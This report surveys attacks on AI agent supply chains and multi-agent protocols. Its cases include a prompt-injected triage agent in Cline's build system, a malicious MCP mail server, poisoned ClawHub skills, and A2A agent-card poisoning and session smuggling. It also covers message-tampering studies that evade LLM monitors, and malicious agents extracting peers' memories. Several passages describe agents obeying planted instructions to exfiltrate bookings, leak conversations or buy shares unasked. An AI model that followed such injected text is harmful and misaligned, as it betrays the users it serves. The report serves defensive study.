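Cline's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low. Bargury thinks it should be rated as high as possible. Likhith also considers OpenClaw dangerous to install secretly, because its background service could give an attacker lasting access. However, Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), notes that the command did not install or start this service. The low rating fairly describes the harm done, but it reflects little of the risk from the vulnerability, which the attacker could just as easily have used to install a password stealer.

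Bargury believes the attacker was a bug hunter. A day earlier, the same account had attacked a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic, and the harmless payload fits this explanation.

### Permitted at every hop

At each hop, the attacker used a permission that somebody had granted for a sensible reason.

| Hop | What the owner had permitted | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
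| Stranger to issue | Anyone may report a bug | Text in the agent's prompt |
| Issue to triage agent | The agent may run commands | Control of a temporary computer |
| Triage workflow to cache | Any workflow on the main branch may store files | Files that the nightly workflow would run |
| Nightly workflow to registry | The workflow may publish test versions | Tokens that also covered finished releases |
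| Registry to user | A trusted package may run a script on installation | Commands on users' computers |

The second hop first gave the stranger power they should not have had. Cline writes that giving a language model shell access while it processes untrusted input in a build system amounts to giving every GitHub user that access. The triage agent was a confused deputy with little authority of its own. It could read the code and write to issues but could not change the code, and the only secret directly within its reach was the key Cline used to pay for Claude. Without the shared cache, the attack might have cost Cline little more than some Anthropic credit. The cache connected this weak job to the powerful one, and the triage workflow's settings did not show the connection, because GitHub gives every workflow access to the cache even if its settings never mention one.

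A monitor that looks for forbidden actions would have flagged very little, because developers routinely install packages, workflows routinely fill caches, and npm accepted a valid token from the right account. StepSecurity caught the release by comparing it with earlier ones. Earlier releases had come from GitHub Actions with a provenance attestation, a signed record that links a package to its source code and the workflow that built it. Version 2.3.0 came from an ordinary user account and had no attestation. Khan's evidence was also a departure from routine, since a clean-up step that normally prints several lines had printed nothing.

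Before the bad release, Cline's audit compared published versions with the source code and correctly found that they matched. But such an audit cannot reveal a stolen token that the thief hasn't used yet. To rule that out, Cline would have had to check that npm rejected the old token, which is roughly what its new procedure requires.

### A mail tool that turned on its users

In September 2025, another npm package's author had harmed its users. The package, postmark-mcp, was an MCP server that let AI assistants send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. Koi, the security firm that discovered the problem, found that the first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every email to the author, hiding his address from the other recipients.

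Postmark had never published a server on npm and calls the package an impersonation. According to Koi, the author copied the code from Postmark's real GitHub repository. When Koi asked him for an explanation, he deleted the package without replying, but copies already installed kept forwarding mail.

Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to 15 September and the last, 1.0.18, to 17 September, so the tool was harmless for two days at most. This weakens Koi's account, in which users had come to trust the tool before it turned malicious. Koi also estimates that the tool's author received 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, based on 1,500 downloads a week and a guess that a fifth of them were in use. The Hacker News (2025) gives 1,643 downloads in total. Nobody has published a count of actual victims.

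The assistant filled in a recipient, a subject and a message, and the server's code added the hidden recipient afterwards, without any prompt injection. In the code that Snyk reproduces, the server then reported success to the assistant, along with the intended recipient and the subject. A better model would not have prevented this, because the extra address never entered its context window. The server sent the mail using a key to the user's Postmark account, which the user had given it for that purpose.

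In the Cline case, an outsider had to obtain the developers' authority. The author of postmark-mcp already had the right to publish new versions of his package, so a signed record of the package's origin would only have confirmed that he had published it.

### How common are hostile tools and skills?

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions for the model in a tool's description, much as an attacker can hide them in an A2A agent card. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, took a snapshot of the official MCP registry in August 2026 and obtained source code for 14,353 of its 21,643 servers. A scanner that searches for typical phrases found no tool poisoning. Statistically, this means that fewer than about 0.03% of servers have poisoning the scanner can recognise. It could still have missed disguised instructions, and none of its eight categories of weakness clearly covers a hidden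 email recipient.

Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. In 40.6% of them, the meaning or destination of something changed while its name stayed the same. Most of these servers had only reworded their descriptions. More seriously, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved the address that users' software connects to onto a different host. Kraishan assumes that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and MCP has no way of notifying the user. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so it can't be used to detect changes in what a tool does.

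Agent skills have a worse record. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines skills from two community registries. Snyk and Koi each examined ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues) reports the marketplace's own verdicts as of 31 May 2026 and Koi's figures.

| Count | Skills examined | Found malicious | Method |
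|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 (0.16%) | Pattern search, test runs, then two human reviewers |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 (1.9%) | Automated scan, then human confirmation |
| Koi | 2,857 | 341 (11.9%) | Audit by the company, later updated to 824 skills as ClawHub grew |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 (0.3%) | Automated verdict, nearly always by GPT-5.5 |

The count by Liu and colleagues is the best documented. They used a pattern search to find 4,287 candidate skills, then ran them on isolated machines stocked with fake passwords. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, and a skill counted as malicious only if two reviewers independently judged it so. The registries later removed all 157 skills that met this standard. The true number is higher, because 1.9% of a sample of 413 rejected candidates turned out to be attacks the researchers had missed, which would mean about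 80 more among all the rejected candidates. Another 93% of the sample contained triggers that had not fired during the 60-second test, and the study does not establish what those would have done.

The percentages for ClawHub vary partly because a few people upload malicious skills in bulk. Snyk's *Technical Report* (2026) counts a copy under a new name or author as a separate skill, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) traces 703 confirmed malicious skills on ClawHub to 50 accounts. The percentages also depend on when they were measured. Koi's figures date from a wave of attacks early in the year, and ClawHub had removed or blocked many of the skills involved by May. ClawHub's automated review also labelled 25,504 skills "suspicious", which means only that users should check them before use. Adding these to the malicious skills makes over a third of ClawHub look dangerous. The 0.16% from Liu and colleagues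 is the most suitable figure for a confirmed minimum, though it covers neither ClawHub nor private skills.

Registry scanning helps, but users cannot rely on it. ClawHub uses three scanners, and Koc and colleagues found that 82% of the skills flagged by any of them were flagged by only one. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously unknown malicious skills in three registries that already had security checks. Detectors trained on known examples also do badly on skills from new sources. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), the best detector caught 95.6% of malicious skills from sources it had not seen in training but also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones.

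### What the remedies would have stopped

Cline had partly followed the usual advice to give separate jobs separate credentials, since the triage workflow never held the publishing tokens. The separation failed because the triage workflow could write files that the nightly workflow ran. Khan therefore recommends that workflows with publishing rights use no cache, and Cline has adopted this. He also recommends publishing test versions as a separate package with its own credentials. The attacker could then have reached only people who had chosen to run test versions. His simplest proposal is to take away the triage agent's shell and its ability to write files, which it hardly needs for sorting bug reports. That would have stopped this attack at the second hop.

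Using only short-lived tokens would have stopped the release on 17 February. Under trusted publishing, npm accepts releases from a named workflow, which gets a temporary credential for each run. Cline already published this way, as Likhith and Endor Labs both observe, but it had left an old long-lived token active, and the attacker used that. Cline now has no long-lived tokens. Short-lived tokens protect against theft, but not against a compromised build workflow. An attacker with code running inside the nightly workflow could probably have requested a temporary credential there and published immediately. The release would then have carried a valid attestation, and the strange installation script would have been StepSecurity's only evidence of a problem.

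Users can defend themselves by pinning an exact version so that their software never updates on its own. Anyone who had pinned Cline 2.2.3 or postmark-mcp 1.0.15 was safe from these attacks. Pinning also delays security fixes, so some companies prefer to wait a set time before installing new releases. StepSecurity offers a check that rejects npm packages less than two days old. It would have blocked Cline 2.3.0, which was available for only eight hours, but not the malicious postmark-mcp, because its last version appeared on 17 September and the warnings came around 25 September.

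Re-approval would require users to consent again whenever a tool changes. Kraishan proposes this for servers that move to a new host, and wants the registry to record tool definitions so that a user's software can show what changed. For postmark-mcp, this would have worked only if somebody had compared the code. The new line did not change the tool's name, description or inputs, so it would not have triggered a prompt based on those. If users had been prompted for every new version, they would have seen more than a dozen prompts in two days and would probably have stopped reading them.

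Some components can also change without a new version. Unit 42 describes money-radar, a financial advice skill on ClawHub. Each time it ran, it had the agent download a list of products from the publisher's server and recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time, so a pinned and approved copy of the skill could give different advice the next day. Unit 42 suggests watching for connections that a skill's documentation doesn't mention. That can expose a skill like money-radar, but it would have missed postmark-mcp, which sent its stolen copies of emails through Postmark's own servers, the only place it was supposed to connect to. The extra recipient would have shown up only in the mail logs.

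## A hostile agent enters the conversation: agent cards, sessions and intercepted messages

The extra line in postmark-mcp did the same thing to every email, but a hostile peer agent runs on a language model, so it can read what it receives, ask a follow-up question and change its approach if the first one fails. It can also misdescribe itself before anyone gives it work.

An attacker can enter a conversation between agents through the description used to choose which agent gets a task, through the agent at the other end, or through the connection between the agents. The evidence for all three routes comes from demonstrations and laboratory experiments, some of them very small.

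### How one agent hires another

Suppose Ana's assistant reaches the research agent over A2A. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The research firm publishes an agent card, a short file with the agent's name, a description, its skills, the address for requests and the way to log in. Ana's assistant can fetch the card from a fixed location on the firm's website, find it in a catalogue, or already have it in its settings.
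2. The assistant compares the cards it has and chooses an agent for the job.
3. It sends a message, and the research agent opens a task with its own identifier. If the research agent needs to know more, it marks the task "input required" and asks. The assistant answers under the same identifier, and both sides can draw on the earlier turns.
4. The research agent returns its result, and the assistant uses it to write an answer for Ana.

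A2A does not specify how the assistant should choose an agent. Ghumare (2026) points out in *A2A v1.0* that cards describe skills only by names, tags and examples. Matching a task to an agent therefore requires either a model call or a routing table, which is a fixed list, written by the developer, of which agent does what.

The protocol deliberately lets a remote agent ask questions partway through a task. The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives the example of a user who wants a flight and a remote agent that asks where from and where to. It also treats agents as opaque, meaning that they cooperate without showing each other their plans, memory or tools. This lets the research firm sell its agent's services without revealing how the agent works, but Ana's assistant can judge the agent only by its card and messages.

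The remote agent also lacks information. The cloud data company Eon runs some of its own agents over A2A. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026), Eon reports that the protocol does not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough provenance for a second person to check the answer. An agent that has its own rights and cannot tell whom it is serving can end up using those rights for someone who lacks them, as the compiler at Tymshare did.

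Public use of A2A is still modest. In September 2026, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a directory that grades published cards, listed 421 providers, 258 of which met the version 1.0.0 specification. Rijo (2026) found in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* that 5 of 22 AI firms used the protocol in November.

### A card that wins every task

SpiderLabs, a research team at the security company LevelBlue, tested whether a false agent card could win work for a rogue agent. LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* describes a client agent that dealt with the user and could pass work to four others: one repeated text, one reported the weather, one converted currencies and one was the rogue. The rogue's card contained a claim that it did everything well and an instruction always to pick it. When the tester asked what one pound was worth in dollars, the client agent chose the rogue over the currency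 converter.

In its written reasoning, the model calls the converter the most appropriate agent, but then chooses the rogue for its versatility and supposed priority. The rogue's card both exaggerated its skills and included a command, so the test can't show which of them influenced the choice. This matters for defence because a filter might catch the command but could miss an inflated list of skills, which looks like ordinary advertising.

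In this small test, all four agents ran on the tester's own machine and returned fixed replies. LevelBlue shows only one question put to one unnamed model, so the test proves only that an exaggerated agent card can work.

LevelBlue has in mind a more serious attack than stealing a currency question. An intruder who has broken into one agent's computer sees only the work that agent normally gets. By rewriting the agent's card, the intruder can also receive work meant for other agents and read whatever users send with it. The intruder can also return false results, such as a slightly wrong exchange rate, that a later business process would rely on.

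In March 2026, Keysight, a maker of test equipment, simulated a hotel booking in *Agent Card Poisoning*, with instructions for the client agent hidden in the hotel agent's card. The client agent first fetched and stored the agent cards of its remote agents. A user then asked for a room and gave a name, travel dates and payment card details. To plan the booking, the client agent gave its model the request, the full text of the stored agent cards and a list of tools, one of which could send data to any web address. The model followed the hidden instructions and sent the whole booking to the attacker's server, then passed the job to the hotel agent as usual.

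Keysight reports one simulated booking, names no model and gives no success rate. The article ends by presenting a Keysight product that now includes the attack as a test. The example is also odd because a dishonest hotel agent would have received the name, dates and payment card number anyway to book the room. An agent that would never get the job has more to gain from the attack. Because the model reads every stored agent card at once, a poisoned card for a weather service could in principle divert a hotel booking.

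Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* calls this attack context poisoning and lists it beside shadowing, in which a card imitates a trusted agent's card. According to Ghumare, the attacker can copy the whole card and change only the address where the client sends its work. The owner of a trusted agent can also change its card later, much as postmark-mcp's developer changed his code.

### Extra questions before the answer

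In October 2025, Unit 42 demonstrated what a remote agent can do once another agent has given it a task. The team built a financial assistant, which could see the user's portfolio and buy shares, and a hostile research assistant for it to consult. Unit 42 calls the technique agent session smuggling because the remote agent slips extra exchanges into the session after the request and before the expected answer.

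In one demonstration, the user looked at their portfolio and then asked for news about the AI market. The financial assistant passed the news request to the research assistant, which replied with a series of harmless-looking questions. In answering them, the financial assistant disclosed its conversation with the user, its standing instructions and a list of its tools with the inputs each one expects. Its log has 17 entries between the request for news and the news itself.

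In the other demonstration, the research assistant sent extra processing requirements instead of questions. The financial assistant took four actions the user had not requested and bought 10 shares on the user's behalf. The market news then arrived as normal. Unit 42 assumed the attacker already knew about the buying tool, either from public information or from an earlier round of questions.

Both users got the news they had asked for. Unit 42 saw the extra exchanges because it used a developer interface that displays every internal step, but an ordinary chat window would show only the financial assistant's final answer. The user would presumably have discovered the purchase later from an account statement, but no similar record would have revealed the leaked conversation.

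Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself. The research assistant used the session as the specification describes, and legitimate and prying questions arrive in the same form. Ana's research agent has good reason to ask which country a supplier is based in. It might then ask for the invoice and earlier letters from the same supplier, and ask what other printers charge. No question is much stranger than the one before it, and the agent can choose each one based on the last answer.

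The weakness is in client agents that trust their partners by default, and Unit 42 expects it in any protocol that keeps a session's history. It considers the risk lower where one administrator runs all the agents. It also thinks MCP servers are less suited to the attack, since they usually run fixed code and keep no record of the conversation. Unit 42 had not seen session smuggling in real use, and two successful demonstrations give little indication of how often the attack would succeed against a given model.

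A hostile agent can also exploit the way A2A handles requests for credentials. An agent that needs a password or an approval partway through a task can mark the task "auth required", and the client agent may pass the request to its own user. The specification recommends sending credentials over a separate secure channel, because every agent along the way could read them in ordinary messages. According to Ghumare, it also forbids agents to treat this state as permission for anything. Even with these rules, the client agent still has to judge whether the other agent should be asking for a password.

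### Rewriting messages between honest agents

An attacker who controls neither agent in a conversation may still decide what one of them reads. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle. (LevelBlue's title is nearly the same, but its attacker is one of the agents.) In He and Lin's version, the attacker can intercept and replace messages going to a single victim agent. The attacker knows the task but cannot interfere with the other agents, their tools or any other messages, and does not know how the agents are connected or which models they use.

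A language model outside the system writes the replacements. In round t it produces

I(t) = A( I(t−1), M(t), G )

where A is the attacking model, I(t−1) is its previous instruction to the victim, M(t) is the set of messages it has just intercepted and G is the attacker's goal. The model first assesses how far its last instruction has advanced the goal and then adjusts the next one. The victim's replies travel to the other agents over connections that the attacker never touches.

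He and colleagues used the AutoGen and Camel toolkits to build groups of GPT-4o agents. The groups answered multiple-choice biology and physics questions from MMLU and solved short programming problems from HumanEval and MBPP. In some runs the attacker wanted the group to refuse to help, and in others to give a particular false output. This output was a letter four places after the right one for the multiple-choice questions, and for the programs it was an extra function, presented as a safety check, that scans the names of the user's files and folders.

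The researchers arranged the agents in four ways. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a tree, pairs of agents discuss the problem and report to a parent agent, and the two parents then decide. In the complete arrangement, every agent can talk to every other agent, and in the random one, the connections change with each task. In these last two arrangements, a separate model reads the discussion and decides the answer. With AutoGen, the attack succeeded in the following percentages of cases.

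| Goal and task | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong letter, biology | 93.1 | 40.7 | 43.9 | 51.5 |
| Added function, HumanEval | 95.2 | 90.4 | 96.3 | 82.6 |
| Refusal, biology | 96.3 | 93.7 | 94.9 | 89.2 |
| Refusal, HumanEval | 86.5 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 84.9 |

The chain did worst when the attacker pushed a wrong letter, because only its first agent receives the original question. Once the attacker has persuaded the second agent, the third has only that agent's answer to go by. In the complete arrangement, the other agents could object and often did. The attacker succeeded more than 40% of the time even though its letter wasn't among the four MMLU options, A to D. A wrong letter from that list would have been harder to spot.

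The other agents rarely stopped the added function, probably because the program still did what the task required. He et al. write that refusal was the easier goal on all tasks. Their figures support this for the multiple-choice questions, but on the programming problems the added function usually succeeded more often than refusal.

The attack's success depended heavily on the victim's position. On the biology questions, attacking the second of three speakers in the complete arrangement produced the wrong letter in 43.9% of cases, while attacking the third produced it in 95.3%, presumably because nobody spoke afterwards to correct the error. In the tree, moving the attack from a child to a parent raised the rate from 40.7% to 67.4%. More insistent prompts also worked better. With the mildest of three prompt styles, the attack on the child succeeded in only 19.5% of cases.

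The researchers also attacked two existing systems in which agents play the staff of a software company. MetaGPT, whose agents work in a chain, produced the added function in 75.7–100% of cases, whichever agent they targeted. In ChatDev, intercepting messages to the chief executive or the chief product officer worked in 0% of cases on all three sets of tasks. Intercepting messages to the chief technology officer worked in 45.4–55.9% of cases, and intercepting messages to the programmer worked in 60.1–69.3%.

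The executives' distance from the code doesn't seem to explain why attacks on them succeeded less often. MetaGPT's product manager is just as far from the code, and attacks there succeeded in at least 90% of cases. He et al. examined ChatDev and found that it prescribes a goal and an output for each phase, which leaves less room for a stray instruction to spread. This is the study's most useful result for designers of such systems, although it rests on a single program.

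### Quieter tampering

These experiments included no check for forged messages. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, August 2025) added a defender, a language model that checked whether each message fitted the sender, whether it was relevant to the current task, and whether it contained anything malicious or unusual.

Their attack, MAST, makes small changes over several rounds instead of one large one. At each round an attack model chooses which agent to mislead and how, or decides to leave the messages alone. The researchers trained it by simulating many sequences of attacks, scoring each step and teaching the model to prefer the better steps. A rewritten message m′ must also stay close to the original m:

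P(m′, m) ≥ 0.80 and E(m′, m) > 0.92

E is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the two whole messages, the measure that Ravia described for Copilot's search. P compares the messages' subjects, predicates and objects separately and averages the results. Two messages can score as similar and still contradict each other. For example, a sentence that calls a supplier solvent would probably score as very similar to one that calls it insolvent.

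Across six sets of tasks and three arrangements of agents, MAST reached its goal in 71.8–95.3% of cases. Its stealth scores, based on the defender's verdicts on the messages, ranged from 67.5% to 82.6%. Under the same defender, the Agent-in-the-Middle attack's stealth scores were 29.6–48.5% when it aimed at a particular output and 12.1–31.9% when it aimed at a refusal. This kind of check therefore catches blunt persuasion fairly well but misses much of the careful rewriting.

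The two sets of success rates are not directly comparable, because MAST's attack model sets its own goal for each task and can pick one within reach, whereas He's attacker had to achieve a fixed goal. The results still suggest that attackers don't need a leading model. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, succeeded in 28.3–34.2% of cases before the training and 72.3–84.5% after it, while an untrained GPT-4o succeeded in 51.2–63.7%.

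Success and stealth are also scored separately, so the scores may understate how well a defender could do by ending the session at the first suspicious message. If an attack needed five altered messages, and each had an independent 75% chance of passing, all five would pass about 24% of the time (0.75⁵). Whether such a strict rule is practical depends on how often the defender flags honest messages, which neither score measures.

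Both studies assume the attacker is already on the connection. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that toolkits such as AutoGen and MetaGPT mostly run their agents within one program, where an attacker who can change messages has usually taken over the machine already. The threat is more realistic for agents on different servers, which A2A is meant to connect.

### What a signature proves

Three defences come up repeatedly: signed cards, signed messages and checks that a peer stays on topic. The table shows how each one fares against the routes described above. Yan and colleagues provide some measurements for the topic check, and the other entries are inferred from how each defence works.

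| Attack | Signed cards | Signed messages | Topic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider alters or imitates a card | Stop it, if the client knows the right key | No effect | No effect |
| An agent's owner publishes a boastful or poisoned card | No effect | No effect | Too late, since the model has already read the card |
| An identified peer asks for too much or gives orders | No effect | Preserve evidence | Catch crude attempts |
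| An identified peer gives a false answer | No effect | Preserve evidence | No effect |
| An outsider rewrites messages | No effect | Stop it | Catch blunt changes |

To sign a card, the provider first puts it into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, so that the same content always gives the same text. It then computes a signature from that text with a private key. The client agent puts the card it receives into the same form and checks the signature with the provider's public key. If anyone has changed even the address, the check fails. The check would expose a shadowing card that claimed to come from the original provider. It would also help in LevelBlue's scenario if the signing key was not on the computer the intruder had broken into.

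The client agent also has to know whose key it is using. A signature may include the web address of the public key, so an impostor can sign a card with their own key, link to that key, and pass the check. The Agentic AI Foundation presents signed cards as a way to verify identity. Ghumare, writing for the same foundation, makes the narrower claim that signing protects the card's integrity, and says the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

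In SpiderLabs' demonstration, the rogue agent's own card contained the boast, so a valid signature would not have helped, just as a signed record of origin would not have helped the users of postmark-mcp. Unit 42's research assistant could also have had a signed card and a valid identity. Unit 42 recommends signed cards but notes that they don't prevent someone from subverting a trusted agent.

For messages, A2A relies mainly on TLS, the encryption that also protects ordinary websites. TLS keeps outsiders from reading or changing a message between the two ends of a connection. It does not help if the attacker controls an intermediary where the connection ends, such as a company gateway that decrypts traffic and sends it on. Signing each message would close this gap, provided the signature covers the task's identifier and the message's place in the session as well as the text. Otherwise, an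 attacker could reuse an old, genuine message. Such signatures would stop the attacks by He and by Yan, because both depend on the victim accepting text that its partner never sent. If an agent in the middle legitimately summarises or rewrites what it receives, the parties need something broader, such as a signed record of the whole task.

Version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification calls for only part of this, and it separates requirements from recommendations and options. Developers must encrypt traffic in production, and a remote agent must authenticate every request. The client agent should check the remote server's certificate. Providers may sign their cards, and clients should verify at least one signature before trusting a card. The security chapter does not call for signatures on individual messages.

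According to Ghumare, version 0.3 added the signature field to cards in July 2025, and version 1.0 specified exactly how to produce and check signatures. The official software kits include functions for both steps, but developers have to connect them. AG2's *Card Signing* describes signing and verification in AG2, a framework for building agents, as separate options that are off by default. A provider can therefore publish an unsigned card and still comply with the current standard, and a client can accept that card without breaking any absolute requirement.

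The specification also requires implementations to sanitise content from users to prevent injection attacks, but no reliable method exists for sanitising text that a language model will read.

### Keeping a peer on the subject

Unit 42 proposes a check it calls context grounding. At the start of a session, the client agent records the topic of the user's request. It compares each later message from the remote agent with this record and ends the session if the conversation drifts too far. Unit 42 reports no test of the idea.

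The check would have a good chance of stopping the share purchase, since buying shares has little to do with summarising the news. The questions would be harder to catch, because a research assistant that asks which companies the user owns can say it is tailoring the news, and this may even be true. The threshold has to be loose enough to allow useful questions, and a patient attacker can stay within it. The closest test of such a check is Yan's defender, which judged relevance to the task among other things. It gave good stealth scores to an attacker trained to stay close to the original messages.

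Unit 42 has more confidence in human approval through a channel that the model cannot influence. This would have stopped the purchase if the user was paying attention, but it would not have stopped the leak unless the user also had to approve every answer to a question. Unit 42 also suggests showing users their agents' actions in real time. A user who had only asked for the news would then have been shown all 17 entries, and few people would probably read them.

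A simpler measure is to give the other agent less influence. If Ana's assistant uses a routing table instead of asking its model to choose, the descriptions on the cards never need to enter the model's context window, so neither the boast nor the hidden instructions can affect the model. Ana loses automatic discovery of new agents, one of A2A's selling points, but a small studio with one research firm has little need for it.

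The same approach works within a session. ChatDev resisted some of He's attacks because it fixed what each phase should produce. Similarly, a client agent can accept only a number from a currency converter, and so reject any instruction to make a purchase or request for the user's portfolio. The converter can still send a wrong exchange rate. If the rate is 2% off, the message still comes from the right agent, has a valid signature and is on topic, so the client agent will notice the error only if it can compare the rate with another source.

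## One malicious agent in a chain of independently run agents

Ana's assistant deals with the research agent directly, so it knows where a false answer came from. If the research agent passes half the job to another firm's agent, which passes part of it to a third, Ana can no longer tell who did what. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) put one malicious agent into such a chain and measured the damage. They also designed a signed record of the whole task and an auditor that reads it and names a culprit.

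### Hop-by-hop delegation

Many multi-agent systems have an orchestrator, an agent that splits up a task and hands the parts to sub-agents. Hop-by-hop delegation does without one:

1. The user sends a task to the agent whose advertised skills fit it best.
2. That agent's model decides which part of the task to do itself and which agent should get the rest. To help it decide, the model sees the other agents' advertised skills and a few similar tasks from its own memory.
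3. The agent does its part, writes a new description of what remains, and sends the next agent three things: the user's original task, all the work completed so far, and the remaining work.
4. The next agent does the same. When an agent judges that nothing remains, it sends the final answer to the user.

No one plans the task in advance or sees all of it being carried out. This suits firms that want to keep their models and memories private, but each agent has to rely on its predecessor's account of what the user asked and what earlier agents found. Every agent is also expected to rewrite the remaining work, so a malicious rewrite looks much like an honest one.

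The attacker controls one agent, either because it was malicious from the start or because someone has taken it over, for example by prompt injection. The malicious agent sees the other agents' names and advertised skills, the original task, and any work that reaches it. It can send any message to another agent or the user, and it can drop or delay a task. Unlike He's attacker, it can't read or alter messages between other agents. It also can't send messages in their names. But the message it passes on contains all the earlier agents' work, which it can change if the system is unprotected.

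Laws and colleagues ran the attacks on AgentNet, an existing hop-by-hop system, with groups of four agents. The 20 tasks came from HiddenBench, which divides the facts needed for an answer among the agents so that none can solve the problem alone. The groups attempted each task five times, with one randomly chosen agent acting maliciously. Without an attacker, groups running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 91% of the tasks, and groups running Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, solved 38%.

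### Wrong answers

The table gives the share of tasks that the group had solved without an attacker and got wrong with one.

| What the malicious agent does | GPT-6.1 Sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the user a wrong answer | 100% | 100% |
| Tells an honest agent to send a wrong answer | 86% | 91% |
| Passes on a false result of its own | 46% | 86% |
| Rewrites the user's task | 100% | 100% |
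| Changes, deletes or adds to the record of earlier work | 43% | 56% |

These figures count only the runs in which the task reached the malicious agent. With GPT-6.1 Sol, that happened in about 70% of runs, so an agent that lied to the user spoiled roughly 70% of the tasks the group would otherwise have solved. The Qwen figures come from only 19 to 25 runs per attack. They are probably also too high, because Qwen solves only 38% of its tasks and would have failed some of these tasks on a second attempt even without an attack.

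The less reliable attacks are harder to trace. An agent that always delivers the wrong answer itself soon looks suspicious. If it instead passes a false fact to the next agent, any wrong answer comes from an honest agent. GPT-6.1 Sol groups recovered from this more than half the time, presumably because the false fact clashed with what the other agents knew. When the malicious agent openly asked for a wrong answer, some honest agents noticed and gave the right one.

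### Higher bills and longer waits

An attacker may prefer to make an answer more expensive to produce without changing it. The next table compares attacked runs with normal ones. Each cell lists GPT-6.1 Sol first and Qwen second.

| What the malicious agent does | Time | Input tokens | Hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the least capable agent | 2.7× / 2.3× | 3.7× / 1.6× | 6.7× / 3.3× |
| Keeps sending the task out and asking for it back | 2.4× / 2.1× | 3.5× / 2.3× | 12.3× / 9.8× |
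| Pads the task with useless text | 1.3× / 1.4× | 7.7× / 1.5× | 1.4× / 1.4× |
| Declares itself the coordinator | 2.7× / 3.2× | 5.8× / 4.1× | 12.3× / 8.6× |

Padding increased the input tokens in a GPT-6.1 Sol run by a factor of 7.7, from about 24,000 to nearly 190,000. The honest agents' operators paid for most of the increase, since every later agent had to read the padding. The user would have noticed little, because the run took only 1.3 times as long and the answer was still right 84% of the time. The size of the increase mostly reflects how much text the researchers chose to add. They had to add less for Qwen because its context window was smaller. In principle, an attacker can add enough text to fill the window.

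Sending a task to the least capable agent hurt accuracy most with GPT-6.1 Sol, where it fell to 74%. With Qwen, accuracy rose from 38% to 43%. Laws and colleagues suggest that the extra hops gave the agents more chances to pool their facts.

One message can steal data and run up a bill at the same time. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents act for different people. The attacker sent one agent a message disguised as a relay game, with instructions to send back private data from its user's wallet, pick another agent and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then circulated for over twelve minutes and triggered more than 100 model calls, which were billed to the owners of the victim agents.

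### Extracting a peer's memory

In AgentNet, an agent's memory holds tasks that its group solved during training. The malicious agent asked a peer to return what was stored in the peer's memory. In a commercial network, that memory could contain details of other customers' business.

With GPT-6.1 Sol, the malicious agent obtained 94% of the target's relevant memories, meaning the few that the target had retrieved for the current task. When it asked every honest agent in turn, it obtained 93% of theirs. With Qwen, it obtained 55% in both cases because Qwen refused more often. These percentages measure how closely the wording of the stolen text matches the original. The target's whole memory may hold far more than it retrieved for the task, and an attacker could presumably reach other parts of it by changing the subject.

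GPT-6.1 Sol protected its standing instructions much better, leaking 1% of them, against 33% for Qwen. Laws and colleagues attribute this to training, since OpenAI teaches its models not to disclose such instructions. The researchers kept AgentNet's original prompts and added no rule that memories were confidential, so the 94% figure comes from agents that had not been told to keep them secret. Agents also revealed which model they ran on, usually naming the right family but the wrong version, for scores of 66% and 52%.

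The shape of the network also affects how much private data leaks. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) planted private details in one agent's memory and had another agent try to extract them over ten rounds. More details leaked when the network had more connections and when the attacker was closer to the target, and most of the leakage came in the early rounds. Letting any agent hand work to any other makes delegation easy, but it also lets a malicious agent message every other agent directly and try to extract what is in its memory.

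An attacker can obtain private data from an agent without contacting it directly. In another Microsoft Research test, the attacker told one agent that it was a second agent's "onboarding buddy" and should report back on the second agent's setup. The first agent wrote a friendly questionnaire and, over five messages, collected a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact, which it passed to the attacker. The victim's agent had talked only to an honest peer, and nothing in the conversation indicated that anyone else was involved.

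### A record that links every step

A signature on each message would show that the honest peer had written the questionnaire, but not what had prompted it. The verified execution trace designed by Laws and colleagues also ties each message to the one before. At step i, the agent writes

m(i) = (task ID, time, i, deadline, sender, receiver, result, remaining work, allowed agents, H(m(i−1)))

and signs H(m(i)). H is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single letter gives a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same one. Since each message contains the fingerprint of its predecessor, a change to any step breaks the link to the next. Repairing the link would change the next message as well, and so invalidate its author's signature.

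The user writes and signs message 0, which sets the deadline and lists the agents allowed to take part. Each agent adds its message and signature to the trace, then forwards the whole trace. The receiver can check only the last signature or the whole trace. Checking the whole trace takes milliseconds, while the model calls take seconds, so the researchers recommend it as the default.

Afterwards, an auditor with the trace can prove several things:

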